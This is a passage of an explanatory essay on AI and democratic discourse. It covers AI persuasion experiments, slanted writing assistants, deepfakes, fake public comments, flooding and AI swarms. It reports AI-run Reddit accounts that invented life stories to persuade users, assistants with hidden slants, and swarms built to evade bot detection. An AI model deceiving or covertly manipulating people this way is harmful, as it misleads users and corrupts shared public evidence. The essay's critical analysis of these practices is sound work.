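The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human repliers, and the human figure includes hasty comments, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16. They also left out 583 posts, more than half of the total, because these were later deleted. Users give up nothing by awarding a delta, and nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted. The researchers also didn't compare replies that contained an invented life story with replies that didn't, so we can't tell from the results whether the deception made the AI more persuasive.

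The forum's moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators objected that the researchers had not asked permission and had done more than observe. They noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose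 if they didn't.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the experiment. They argued that the forum's users ask for arguments against their views, that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator, but the university called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance.

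Reddit's top lawyer then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. The university announced an investigation. It said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish.

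The researchers had a point about disclosure, since people may respond differently when they know they are talking to an AI, and a dishonest campaign wouldn't tell them. But this justifies, at most, hiding that an AI wrote the replies. The study didn't require an AI to claim to have survived rape, and people who ask for arguments haven't agreed to receive invented testimony. Reviewing each comment for harm also couldn't detect the loss of trust that worried Gilbert, because it comes from the whole practice and not from any one comment.

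### Writing assistants that take sides

An AI can also change opinions while helping people write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's older model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to some participants that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad.

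People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it was good, and an assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

Participants took only 11.5% of their sentences entirely from the assistant, and even those who spent four to six minutes on their posts wrote more in line with the view it suggested, so laziness doesn't fully explain the effect. Most participants didn't notice the slant. Only 10% of those whose opinion matched it found the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose opinion differed.

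But Jakesch and colleagues gave the assistant an unusually strong slant and chose a topic on which they expected few people to have firm views. They also didn't measure people's opinions before the task. A follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 addressed some of these weaknesses. It covered more contentious questions, including the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that in one experiment with 1,097 people, the researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand, and the control group's views did not shift.

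Reading an AI's suggestions seems to be enough to shift people's views. Scientific American reports that in the newer study, views moved towards the AI's position even among people who used none of its text. Jakesch and colleagues had suggested that people might adopt an opinion because they had just expressed it, but that can't be the whole explanation.

If a company deliberately gives its assistant such a slant and hides it, that is manipulation on the hidden-influence account. An unintended slant is harder to classify, because some philosophers think manipulation requires intention, while others think carelessness is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk holds that a manipulator disregards whether the method of influence shows people reasons for what they are supposed to think or do.

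Klenk's account fits AI well, because developers can select for persuasion without knowing how the persuasion works. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model picked the reply it predicted would change a person's view most. On Klenk's account, a developer who sold such a system to campaigns without checking how it persuaded people would be manipulating voters, even without wanting to deceive anyone. But if a developer had taken reasonable care and still missed a slant, it would make more sense to call the slant a bias.

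### Don't human campaigners do all this already?

People use these tactics too. Campaigns leave awkward facts out of their leaflets, groups with pleasant names conceal their funders, and people invent life stories online. So it would be inconsistent to condemn a chatbot for one-sided arguments that we accept from a canvasser. But this doesn't excuse the invented tenant, because a human who made up the same story would also be manipulating people.

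AI makes manipulation much cheaper. Suppose the landlords' association wants to tell the tenant's story to 100,000 voters in ten-minute conversations. Human canvassers would need about 16,700 hours, which would cost about $333,000 at $20 an hour. Finishing in eight weeks would take 52 people working full-time. If a chatbot conversation costs five cents, the total is $5,000.

Saving the money is not wrong in itself, but the association also no longer needs 52 people to go along with the lie. Any of them could have refused to tell the story or taken it to a newspaper. Setting up the chatbot takes only a few people, although its written instructions and logs could later serve as evidence against them.

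A chatbot's patience seems to matter less. A voter with forty questions about the cap benefits from an adviser that answers them all. Patience becomes pressure if the chatbot keeps coming back after she says no, but she can block it more easily than she can avoid a persistent neighbour.

Susser and colleagues worry more about what technology companies know and how many people they reach. Data that people leave behind can reveal their weaknesses, and a platform can adapt to each user to exploit those weaknesses. The persuasion experiments found only small gains from using personal data, but they mostly tested arguments about policies and candidates, not attempts to find people when they are most anxious.

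Central control makes the clearest difference. Fifty-two canvassers will make different mistakes, some of which will cancel out, but a slant in one widely used assistant pushes everyone the same way, like the shared source that misled Condorcet's voters. Science News warns that such a slant could sway a whole population's position on a policy. Opponents can also watch a television advert and reply to it. But if an assistant suggests half a sentence against the rent cap while the nurse is writing to her brother, the tenants' group will never see it and can't reply.

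## What do deepfakes do to evidence that citizens share?

Citizens who disagree about a politician can still watch the same recording and hear what the politician said. Deepfakes threaten this common evidence because people may believe recordings of things that never happened, and may stop believing recordings of things that did. In experiments, fakes deceive many viewers, though not clearly more than false written reports do. There is less evidence about whether deepfakes make people doubt real recordings, but some philosophers consider this the worse danger.

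### Why recordings matter

People know about most public events only because somebody told them. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings help keep such testimony honest. Sometimes a recording exposes a lie directly. For months in 1974, President Richard Nixon denied having known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated his denials. Then he handed over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. Even his closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks.

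Rini thinks recordings do even more good by deterring lies. Someone who knows that a recording may exist has a reason to tell the truth, even if none ever turns up. In 2017 President Donald Trump fired the FBI director, James Comey. Comey said Trump fired him for refusing to help suppress an investigation. Trump hinted on Twitter that he might have tapes of their conversations, then admitted a month later that he had none. Rini argues that the hint made Comey more believable, because he would have been foolish to lie about conversations that he thought might be on tape.

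She therefore worries more that people will come to distrust all recordings than that they will believe deepfakes. A witness could then lie about a public event and dismiss any contradictory video as a deepfake.

Rini draws on philosophers who compare photographs with paintings. She once saw an 1857 painting of a ruined temple in Sicily that didn't match her memory. A photograph showed that the painter had depicted the temple from an impossible angle. She trusted the photograph because a painting is only as reliable as the painter, whereas looking at a photograph is more like seeing the thing itself. She fears that deepfakes will reduce recordings to the status of paintings, so that a video is only as reliable as whoever made it.

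### How much a video tells us

The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. Harris explains the argument in *Real Fakes* (2022) with Fallis's example of two snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have very similar colouring. The colouring is a reliable sign of venom where there are no king snakes, but a much weaker sign where there are many, even when the snake in front of you is a coral snake. In the same way, deepfakes make genuine videos less informative.

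Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the nurse has heard that the mayor laughed about evictions at a private dinner, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is true. If it happened, there is a 50% chance that a guest's video of it would appear online. If it didn't happen, a video that seems to show it would still appear 0.5% of the time, perhaps because somebody had edited real footage misleadingly. Once she has seen such a video, the probability that the mayor really laughed is:

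(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.005) = 0.0500 / 0.0545 = 0.92, or 92%.

Now suppose that deepfakes are so easy to make that a video would appear in 10% of the cases where nothing happened:

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.05 / 0.14 = 0.36, or 36%.

The video would once have made her almost certain that the story was true. Now she watches it and thinks the story is probably false, and her doubt is reasonable even if the video is genuine.

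A second video used to make the first much more credible. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 reporters and cameras present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, shot from different angles, that showed him doing it. In the nurse's case, a second video from an independent source would raise the probability from 36% to about 74%, even when deepfakes are possible. But someone who can fake one angle can probably fake another, and a second video adds very little if the same forger could have made both. Rini points out that when people demand more footage, forgers will be able to produce it overnight.

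The nurse's estimate depends on how likely someone is to fake this particular scene, not on how many deepfakes exist. Most deepfakes are pornographic, and Harris doubts that these do much to weaken a video of a politician's speech as evidence. He also thinks that a video of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than one of the same politician offering a platitude, although both are equally easy to fake. Whether anyone has made a fake yet may not matter. If the mayor's opponents were about to fake the dinner video when a real one appeared, the nurse could easily have been fooled.

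### Do deepfakes deceive people more than text does?

In autumn 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested whether deepfake videos deceive people more than other fakes do, using 5,724 Americans and weaker fakes than people can make today. They showed participants an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also included an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, as a deepfake video, a fake audio clip or a written story. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not significantly more than the other fakes or an ordinary attack advert did.

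In a second experiment, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. The more sensational a fake was, the more easily they spotted it. 89% recognised a fake of Trump resigning before the election, but only 21% recognised one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan. A forger therefore has to choose between a career-ending scene and a believable one. This fits the argument in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) that deepfake technology is not particularly well suited to producing believable political misinformation.

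To test what an amateur could do, Gillian Murphy and her colleagues had an undergraduate with no special training use publicly available tools to make the most convincing deepfakes he could of two Irish politicians. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 443 people in Ireland then saw or heard one of the invented stories between two true ones. Of those who read the story as text, 6% falsely remembered the event, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a better video made with a paid service.

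The effects on voting intentions were less consistent. The paid-for video reduced people's desire to vote for Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, by 23%, and the audio version reduced it by 31%. The fakes of Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, had no effect on voting intentions. The scandal may matter more than the format, but two stories are too few to tell.

The best-made fakes in the Irish study produced more false memories than text, so the 2020 finding that video has no advantage may not hold for newer deepfakes. In 2026 researchers at Utah Valley University compared fake videos with real ones. They asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure, showed each person one of four videos, and asked again. One real video and one deepfake argued for the measure, and the other two videos, also one real and one deepfake, argued against it. KSL's *AI deepfake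 media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports no statistically significant difference in how real and fake videos affected people's opinions.

The effects may still have differed. If half the participants saw each kind of video, a gap of up to about 8 percentage points in the share who changed their vote could be due to chance. It would also be unsurprising if an argument persuaded people equally well whether the speaker was real or artificial.

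More worryingly, people were bad at judging whether the video they had watched was real. Almost 60% of those who watched a deepfake said it was real, but only 50% of those who watched a real video did. The rest thought it was fake or weren't sure. A viewer's impression that a video was real was therefore no evidence that it was. The most confident participants were three times as likely to be wrong. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* describes earlier research in which Köbis and colleagues also found that people overestimate their ability to spot deepfakes.

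### Harm without belief

A fake can damage someone even if it fools nobody. In January 2018 a Reddit user in Russia asked for a fake video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, with another man. The user predicted that everyone would know it was fake, "but his reputation will be done."

Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested this kind of harm in 2021 on more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Their American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. These were also older fakes, with voice actors and small visual glitches. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that participants found them much less believable than genuine speeches,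 but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, perhaps because opponents already thought poorly of them.

The damage to people's opinion of the politician had largely faded by the end of the week. People who read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video believed the video even less, but that opinion did not recover until then.

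The minority who believed the videos could account for the harm in these averages. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) addresses this by looking separately at people who said they believed a warning and knew the video was fake. The video influenced them too, although the researchers couldn't rule out that their framing of the task contributed. If the result holds, labelling a deepfake will reduce the harm but not remove it.

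### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that deepfakes can benefit people who never make one. As the public learns that recordings can be faked, a politician caught on tape can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Chesney and Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend.

Casting doubt on a real recording can fail badly. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording she had made on her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body. Few people believed him, and he soon resigned.

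*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the strategy in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read a report or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then saw a denial invented by the researchers, in which the politician either said that it is generally hard to know what is true or blamed opponents for spreading misinformation. For comparison, other participants saw no response.

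Both denials worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, which political psychologists consider a medium-sized effect. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

The denials failed to raise support in three of the four tests against video. In the fourth, run in November 2022 just after the midterm elections, a denial that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that partisan feeling may have been stronger then, or that more people had heard of deepfakes. The share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment.

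Video therefore still worked largely as Rini hopes it will, at least until 2022. But people now have far more experience of convincing fakes, and more recently Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) conclude in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* that a politician may be able to discredit genuine footage by calling it a deepfake. In their experiment, a politician either apologised for an incident caught on video or claimed that the video was a deepfake. Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming* reports that the denial earned the politician higher ratings for competence, leadership and credibility, and made people more likely to think that the genuine video had been manipulated.

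The two results can both be true because the studies used different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared denials of video scandals with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology. An apology confirms that the video is real, so a denial could do better than an apology without doing better than silence. The newer experiment shows that lying can work better than apologizing, which is bad for accountability, but it doesn't show that calling a video fake undoes the damage the video caused.

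Partisans may reject a genuine video even when no politician has denied it. In Barari, Lucas and Munger's second experiment, participants saw real leaked footage of President Barack Obama hinting at a deal with the Russian president after the election. Half of the Republicans thought it was authentic, compared with 20% of the Democrats. When the clip instead showed Trump urging Americans to be careful during the pandemic, 81% of Republicans but only 58% of Democrats recognised it as real.

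Sincere suspicion that a video is fake can also do harm. In late 2018, President Ali Bongo of Gabon, who had not appeared in public since a stroke, spoke in a video. Some of his opponents thought he might be dead and took the video for a deepfake. Rini reports that the video was probably genuine, but that the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

### Do warnings make people doubt genuine videos?

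In 2022 the researchers Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow reported two experiments in which general warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos, without making them better at telling real from fake. People who learn only that fakes exist don't know which videos to doubt, so they can do little except doubt all of them a bit more. Given the arithmetic of the dinner video, this may even be the right response, but it is a loss for citizens who need to know what the mayor did.

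Not every warning has this effect. Hameleers and his colleagues gave some participants tips on questioning sources and spotting invented news, but the tips had almost no measurable effect. Just asking people whether something is fake may make them suspicious. In the Irish study, more than three-quarters of participants picked out the invented stories when asked, but 33% also said a true story about the prime minister visiting Gaza was fake.

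There is less evidence that a politician's false denial weakens trust in the media as a whole. Schiff and colleagues found no such effect when they compared denials with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a denial than after an apology, but this may be because an apology confirms the journalists were right. Participants also saw only one or two denials, whereas Rini expects trust to wear away over many public disputes.

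### Haven't people always faked photographs?

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) uses many historical cases to argue that deepfakes are less of a break with the past than people think. The American photographer William Mumler sold portraits that appeared to show people with the ghosts of their relatives. After he stood trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" After the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that ruled the city for two months in 1871, Eugène Appert sold photographs of its supposed atrocities, which he made by posing actors and pasting the heads of real Communards onto their bodies. Newspapers routinely altered pictures too, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody did it.

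People nevertheless came to trust news photographs. Habgood-Coote attributes this to a change in the profession rather than in the camera. Reporters and then news photographers began to treat "fake" as an insult and to build their reputations on not faking. On this view, viewers have always relied on the people who take, edit and publish pictures, and on the penalties those people face for cheating, so looking at a photograph was never like seeing something with your own eyes. Deepfakes make this imperfect system somewhat worse but don't destroy it.

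Rini replies that video has helped to keep photographs reliable, because people can use it to check them. In 2019, for example, a journalist looked for a video to check a strange photograph that seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally. If people can fake video as easily as photographs, there is nothing similar to check the video against. Some of Habgood-Coote's reassurance is also out of date. He wrote that convincing deepfakes required considerable skill and computing power, but the researchers in Utah made ones that most viewers took for real.

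His main point still holds where a reliable organisation checks videos before people see them. Suppose a newspaper checks every video it receives of the mayor's dinner, publishes all the genuine ones and lets through only one fake in twenty. A false video would then reach its readers in 0.5% of the cases where nothing happened, instead of 10%, so seeing a video in the paper would again make the story 92% likely. Even if the paper also rejected half of the genuine videos, the figure would be about 85%.

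This only helps readers who trust the newspaper, and only if the newspaper deserves that trust. In four of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, between 23% and 33% of the people who saw no denial said they trusted the media. If each party's supporters believe only their own outlets, they can all check their sources and still have no evidence in common.

Relying on sources also favours people who already have a reputation. Rini notes that smartphone videos have allowed Black Americans to prove police brutality to a public that didn't believe them. A bystander who films an arrest has no professional standing to lose and no record of accuracy, but her video could persuade strangers because they didn't have to take her word for it. If deepfakes mean that they now do, she will need somebody they trust to check the footage, or a technical record of where it came from.

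## Can AI fake public opinion and crowd out real speakers?

Fake accounts can pose as thousands of people and make an opinion look more popular than it is, whereas a deepfake misleads people about what one person said or did. Fake accounts can also produce so much material that few people ever see what real speakers have written. Companies and governments invented supporters long before AI, but they had to pay people to write for each one, and a language model can now do the writing for almost nothing. Most of the fake accounts that researchers have documented reach hardly anyone. The exceptions tend to reach people through someone they already follow, or to target a small audience, such as a city council.

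### False majorities

Suppose the nurse's city asks for comments on the rent cap through its website, and 1,000 residents reply, 550 of them in favour. An opponent then has a chatbot write 300 more comments against the cap and submits them under invented names. The share of comments in favour falls from 55% to:

550 / (1,000 + 300) = 0.423, or about 42%.

No resident has changed her mind, but the cap now looks unpopular. The city would have to find and delete more than 200 of the 300 fakes to make the cap's supporters a visible majority again.

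It is often reasonable to treat other people's opinions as evidence, as long as they judged independently, like the voters in Condorcet's theorem. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out that fake accounts run by one operator look like many independent judgements, so readers give them too much weight. In the example, readers would count one opponent's opinion 300 times.

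In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, an interview from Georgetown's McCourt School, the researcher Renée DiResta explains that fake accounts can also make a position look more popular than it is just by liking and sharing posts. The same interview describes how Russian state-linked media quoted tweets from journalists their own troll factories had invented.

### The spiral of silence

A false majority could become a real one if it makes people who disagree stop speaking. In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people fear isolation, watch which opinions are gaining ground, and keep quiet when their own seems to be losing. Their silence makes the opinion look weaker, so more people keep quiet. She called this the spiral of silence. To test it, she asked people whether they would want to join in if a stranger on a long train journey brought up a controversial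 subject.

In *The Synthetic Public*, Feofanov (2026) argues that political operators can exploit this fear by faking a majority. How well that would work depends on how much people's sense of public opinion affects whether they speak up, and the evidence suggests the effect is weak. In 2018, Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of only about 0.10. If half of all people think they are in the majority and half of all people speak up, that correlation means 55% of those who think they are in the majority speak up, compared with 45% of those who think they are in the minority.

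A gap of that size could still matter in a close dispute. Suppose the city holds a second round of comments, and the 300 fakes have reduced the willingness of the cap's supporters to speak from 55% to 45%. Instead of 550 comments, they now write:

550 × 45/55 = 450.

The number of real comments for the cap then equals the number against it. Even if the city deleted every fake comment, it would see a tie instead of the clear majority that had existed before.

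This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that all the supporters saw the fakes and believed them. It also assumes that the correlation is entirely causal, though people who dislike arguing may be quicker to assume that others disagree with them. Matthes and his co-authors found the strongest link when people talked with family, friends or neighbours, whose disapproval matters more than that of strangers online. Some people also speak up because they think they are losing, and Noelle-Neumann herself expected a "hard core" to keep talking whatever the majority thought.

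### Flooding

Flooding means drowning out speech by producing large amounts of competing content, without banning anything. In *Censored* (2018), a book about the Chinese internet, the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes it from two other methods governments use to censor: fear, which means threatening to punish people, and friction, which means making information take more time or money to find. Readers may not notice that a discussion has been flooded, whereas those who come across a blocked page know that someone is hiding something.

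Flooding works because people have limited time to read. Suppose a tenant posts what she knows about her landlord in a discussion of the rent cap that has 100 posts. A reader who has time for 20 of them, picked more or less at random, has a 20% chance of seeing hers. If someone adds 900 posts about the city's Christmas lights to the same discussion, the chance falls to 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The tenant is as free to speak as before, and the flooding works even if nobody believes the added posts.

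The Chinese government did something similar with human writers. In 2017 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts published a study of nearly 44,000 social media posts that government workers had written while posing as ordinary citizens. They identified the posts from the leaked emails of the propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. The workers mostly praised China, the Communist Party and its revolutionary heroes, often in bursts when the authorities had reason to fear protests. They almost never argued with the government's critics, though many observers had assumed that they did. King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the purpose was to change the subject. They also estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year, but this figure is much less certain than their findings about the posts' content because it extrapolates from one district to the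 whole country.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides more recent evidence, from a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the chatbot to polish internal status reports. According to the reports, teams flooded conversations critical of the Communist Party with pro-Party or irrelevant posts, among other tactics. One report gave a figure of 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned AI models that the teams ran on their own computers. OpenAI could confirm only some of these claims. If they are accurate, AI was helping a large staff flood discussions but had not yet replaced those workers.

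Platforms can respond to a flood of posts by giving priority to accounts with many followers or a verification badge. But Schroeder and colleagues warn that this favours celebrities, politicians and big brands. The tenant has neither followers nor a badge, so giving those accounts priority could bury her post just as effectively as the posts about Christmas lights did.

### Letters from nobody

Public officials are easier to mislead than the public, because there are fewer of them and they have to read what people send them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than eight million fake comments in favour of repeal, according to *How AI Threatens Democracy* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023). These were easy to detect because over 90% of them duplicated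 others. New York's attorney general later found millions of fake comments opposing repeal too, including 7.7 million from one college student.

A language model can word every comment differently. In 2020 Kreps and Kriner tested whether American state legislators would notice letters written by AI. They wrote letters on six issues and used them to train GPT-3, then one of the most advanced language models, to write hundreds more left-wing and right-wing letters. They then emailed 7,200 legislators about 35,000 letters, some written by humans and some by GPT-3. On three issues, legislators answered both kinds equally often. On the other three, they answered the AI's letters less often, but only by about 2% on average.

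Some legislators later told the researchers that they could recognise AI letters because they knew how their constituents wrote. The response rates suggest that most offices couldn't, or didn't try, and current models write far better than GPT-3. But a reply is weak evidence of influence, because an office may politely answer a letter it doubts, and the experiment didn't measure whether the letters changed how anyone voted.

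Legislators read letters partly to learn how much people care, which polls measure badly. A poll may show that 55% of residents favour a rent cap, but a resident who spends an evening writing about it is probably more affected than one who answers a pollster's question. Once AI can produce a letter in seconds, a letter no longer shows that anyone cared enough to write. Legislators who trust the letters may then respond to people who don't exist, but if they distrust them all, they will ignore real constituents. A way to prove that a writer is a real person would help, though it would have drawbacks too.

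### AI swarms

An AI swarm is a group of AI-run accounts that coordinate while posing as separate people. As Schroeder and colleagues define it, the accounts have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied tones, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts repeat similar messages on a schedule, and platforms catch them by looking for accounts that behave too much alike. Human troll factories can vary their messages, but each worker can keep up only a few convincing characters. A swarm of AI-run accounts could avoid both limits. One account might spend months talking about football in a local group before it mentioned the rent cap, while another joined a parents' forum with a different life story and a different complaint. The swarm could test many versions of an argument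 and use the ones that won agreement across its other accounts.

Some parts of an AI influence campaign already exist. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russia-linked propaganda site that published more articles after it began to use AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The Zurich researchers' accounts passed for human on r/changemyview for months, although a person checked every comment. But thousands of accounts that organise themselves, run millions of small tests and gradually shift a community's norms remain a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues themselves say the harms depend on how platforms, governments and the media respond.

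In a 2026 follow-up, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply the strategy and local knowledge while AI translates messages, varies them and produces them in volume.

The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because a well-run swarm of fake accounts would be hard to detect. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), standard tests exaggerate how well bot detectors work, and the detectors often fail when bots change their personas. Real people also coordinate, and a tenants' group that asks its members to post on the same evening can look a lot like a network of fake accounts.

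### How many people do the fakes reach?

Sceptics can point out that most fake accounts reach almost nobody. During Russia's operation on Twitter around the 2016 American election, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Similarly, one unit in the Chinese status reports recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. When the same user's colleagues apparently ran a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each.

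Better writing doesn't give an operator an audience. OpenAI describes a Russian operator who generated seven tweets with a single prompt, six of which appeared on different accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its product made little difference, but the comparison is convincing because the same model wrote all the tweets at the same time.

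Even high view counts can be misleading. Before the November 2026 midterms, fake videos appeared on X in which celebrities such as Robert De Niro and Cher seemed to attack the Democrats. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reports on 16 such videos carrying the CNN logo. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation, which found that Russian operators used bots to inflate the videos' view counts.

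A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 did much better. Its operators invent a story, pay or recruit social media influencers to spread it among people who are likely to believe it, and let those people pass it on. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University measured the spread of 11 stories about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. One was that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before, so the researchers could track the story by counting posts that mentioned both. In an interview with Dean Jackson, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Linvill said that each story made up on average about 8% of all talk about Zelensky on X in the week after it appeared.

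Linvill argues that such campaigns aim to change what people talk about more than what they believe. In that case they resemble flooding, since they draw attention away from the war and towards invented jewellery. The 8% includes posts that mock a story as well as posts that repeat it, so it doesn't measure belief. The 11 stories were also unusually well documented, so they may have spread further than most. But they show that the failure of most fake accounts is weak evidence about a campaign that can reach real people's followers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance repeated one of the network's stories.

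Spamouflage is a network of China-linked accounts that posed as American voters before the midterms. Linvill told the Associated Press that there was "no chance it tips the balance" in a real political conversation, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). He thinks the network is more effective at suppressing speech, because its accounts often harass members of the Chinese diaspora.

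An attack on one speaker can work without a large audience. The Chinese operators claimed to have made dozens of copies of government critic Hui Bo's account so that people searching for him would find the copies. They also claimed to have provoked him into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints, but by late November 2025 X had restricted his account and a search for his name brought up many imitations.

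Some small audiences also pass on what they hear. OpenAI found 53 articles, many on African news sites, by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who does not seem to exist. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, had generated articles that appeared under his name. The operation's Facebook pages attracted few followers, but people reading the articles had no reason to know that. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues see a wider risk of this kind in Africa, where only 36% of people used the internet in 2025. Internet users there include many journalists, civil servants and politicians, who may mistake a fabricated consensus online for public opinion in their country.

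### When real people post with AI

AI can also change a discussion in which every participant is real. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss three topics for up to ten minutes each: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and a universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

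All four tools made comments longer. Comments averaged about 29 words in the groups with the chat assistant, compared with 19 in the groups without AI. But readers gave more dislikes in every group that had a tool, and those in the groups with the chat assistant or conversation ideas found the comments less informative and of lower quality. The researchers also report that conversations got worse for people who weren't using the AI. However, members took part more equally in the groups with conversation ideas.

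People also became more suspicious of each other. Participants in the groups without AI guessed that about 14% of the others were using it, while those in the groups with an AI tool guessed between 38% and 44%. The higher guesses were partly reasonable, since many participants did use the tools, but on a real platform nobody knows who has used one.

Suggested replies could also make opinions look more popular than they are, even without fake accounts, if they were common across a platform and people chose to agree because it is easy and polite. The tool in the experiment offered participants replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral, and 51% of the replies they chose in the political discussion agreed. We can't tell from the experiment how large this effect is, because it doesn't report how often people would have agreed in their own words.

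### How a public sees itself

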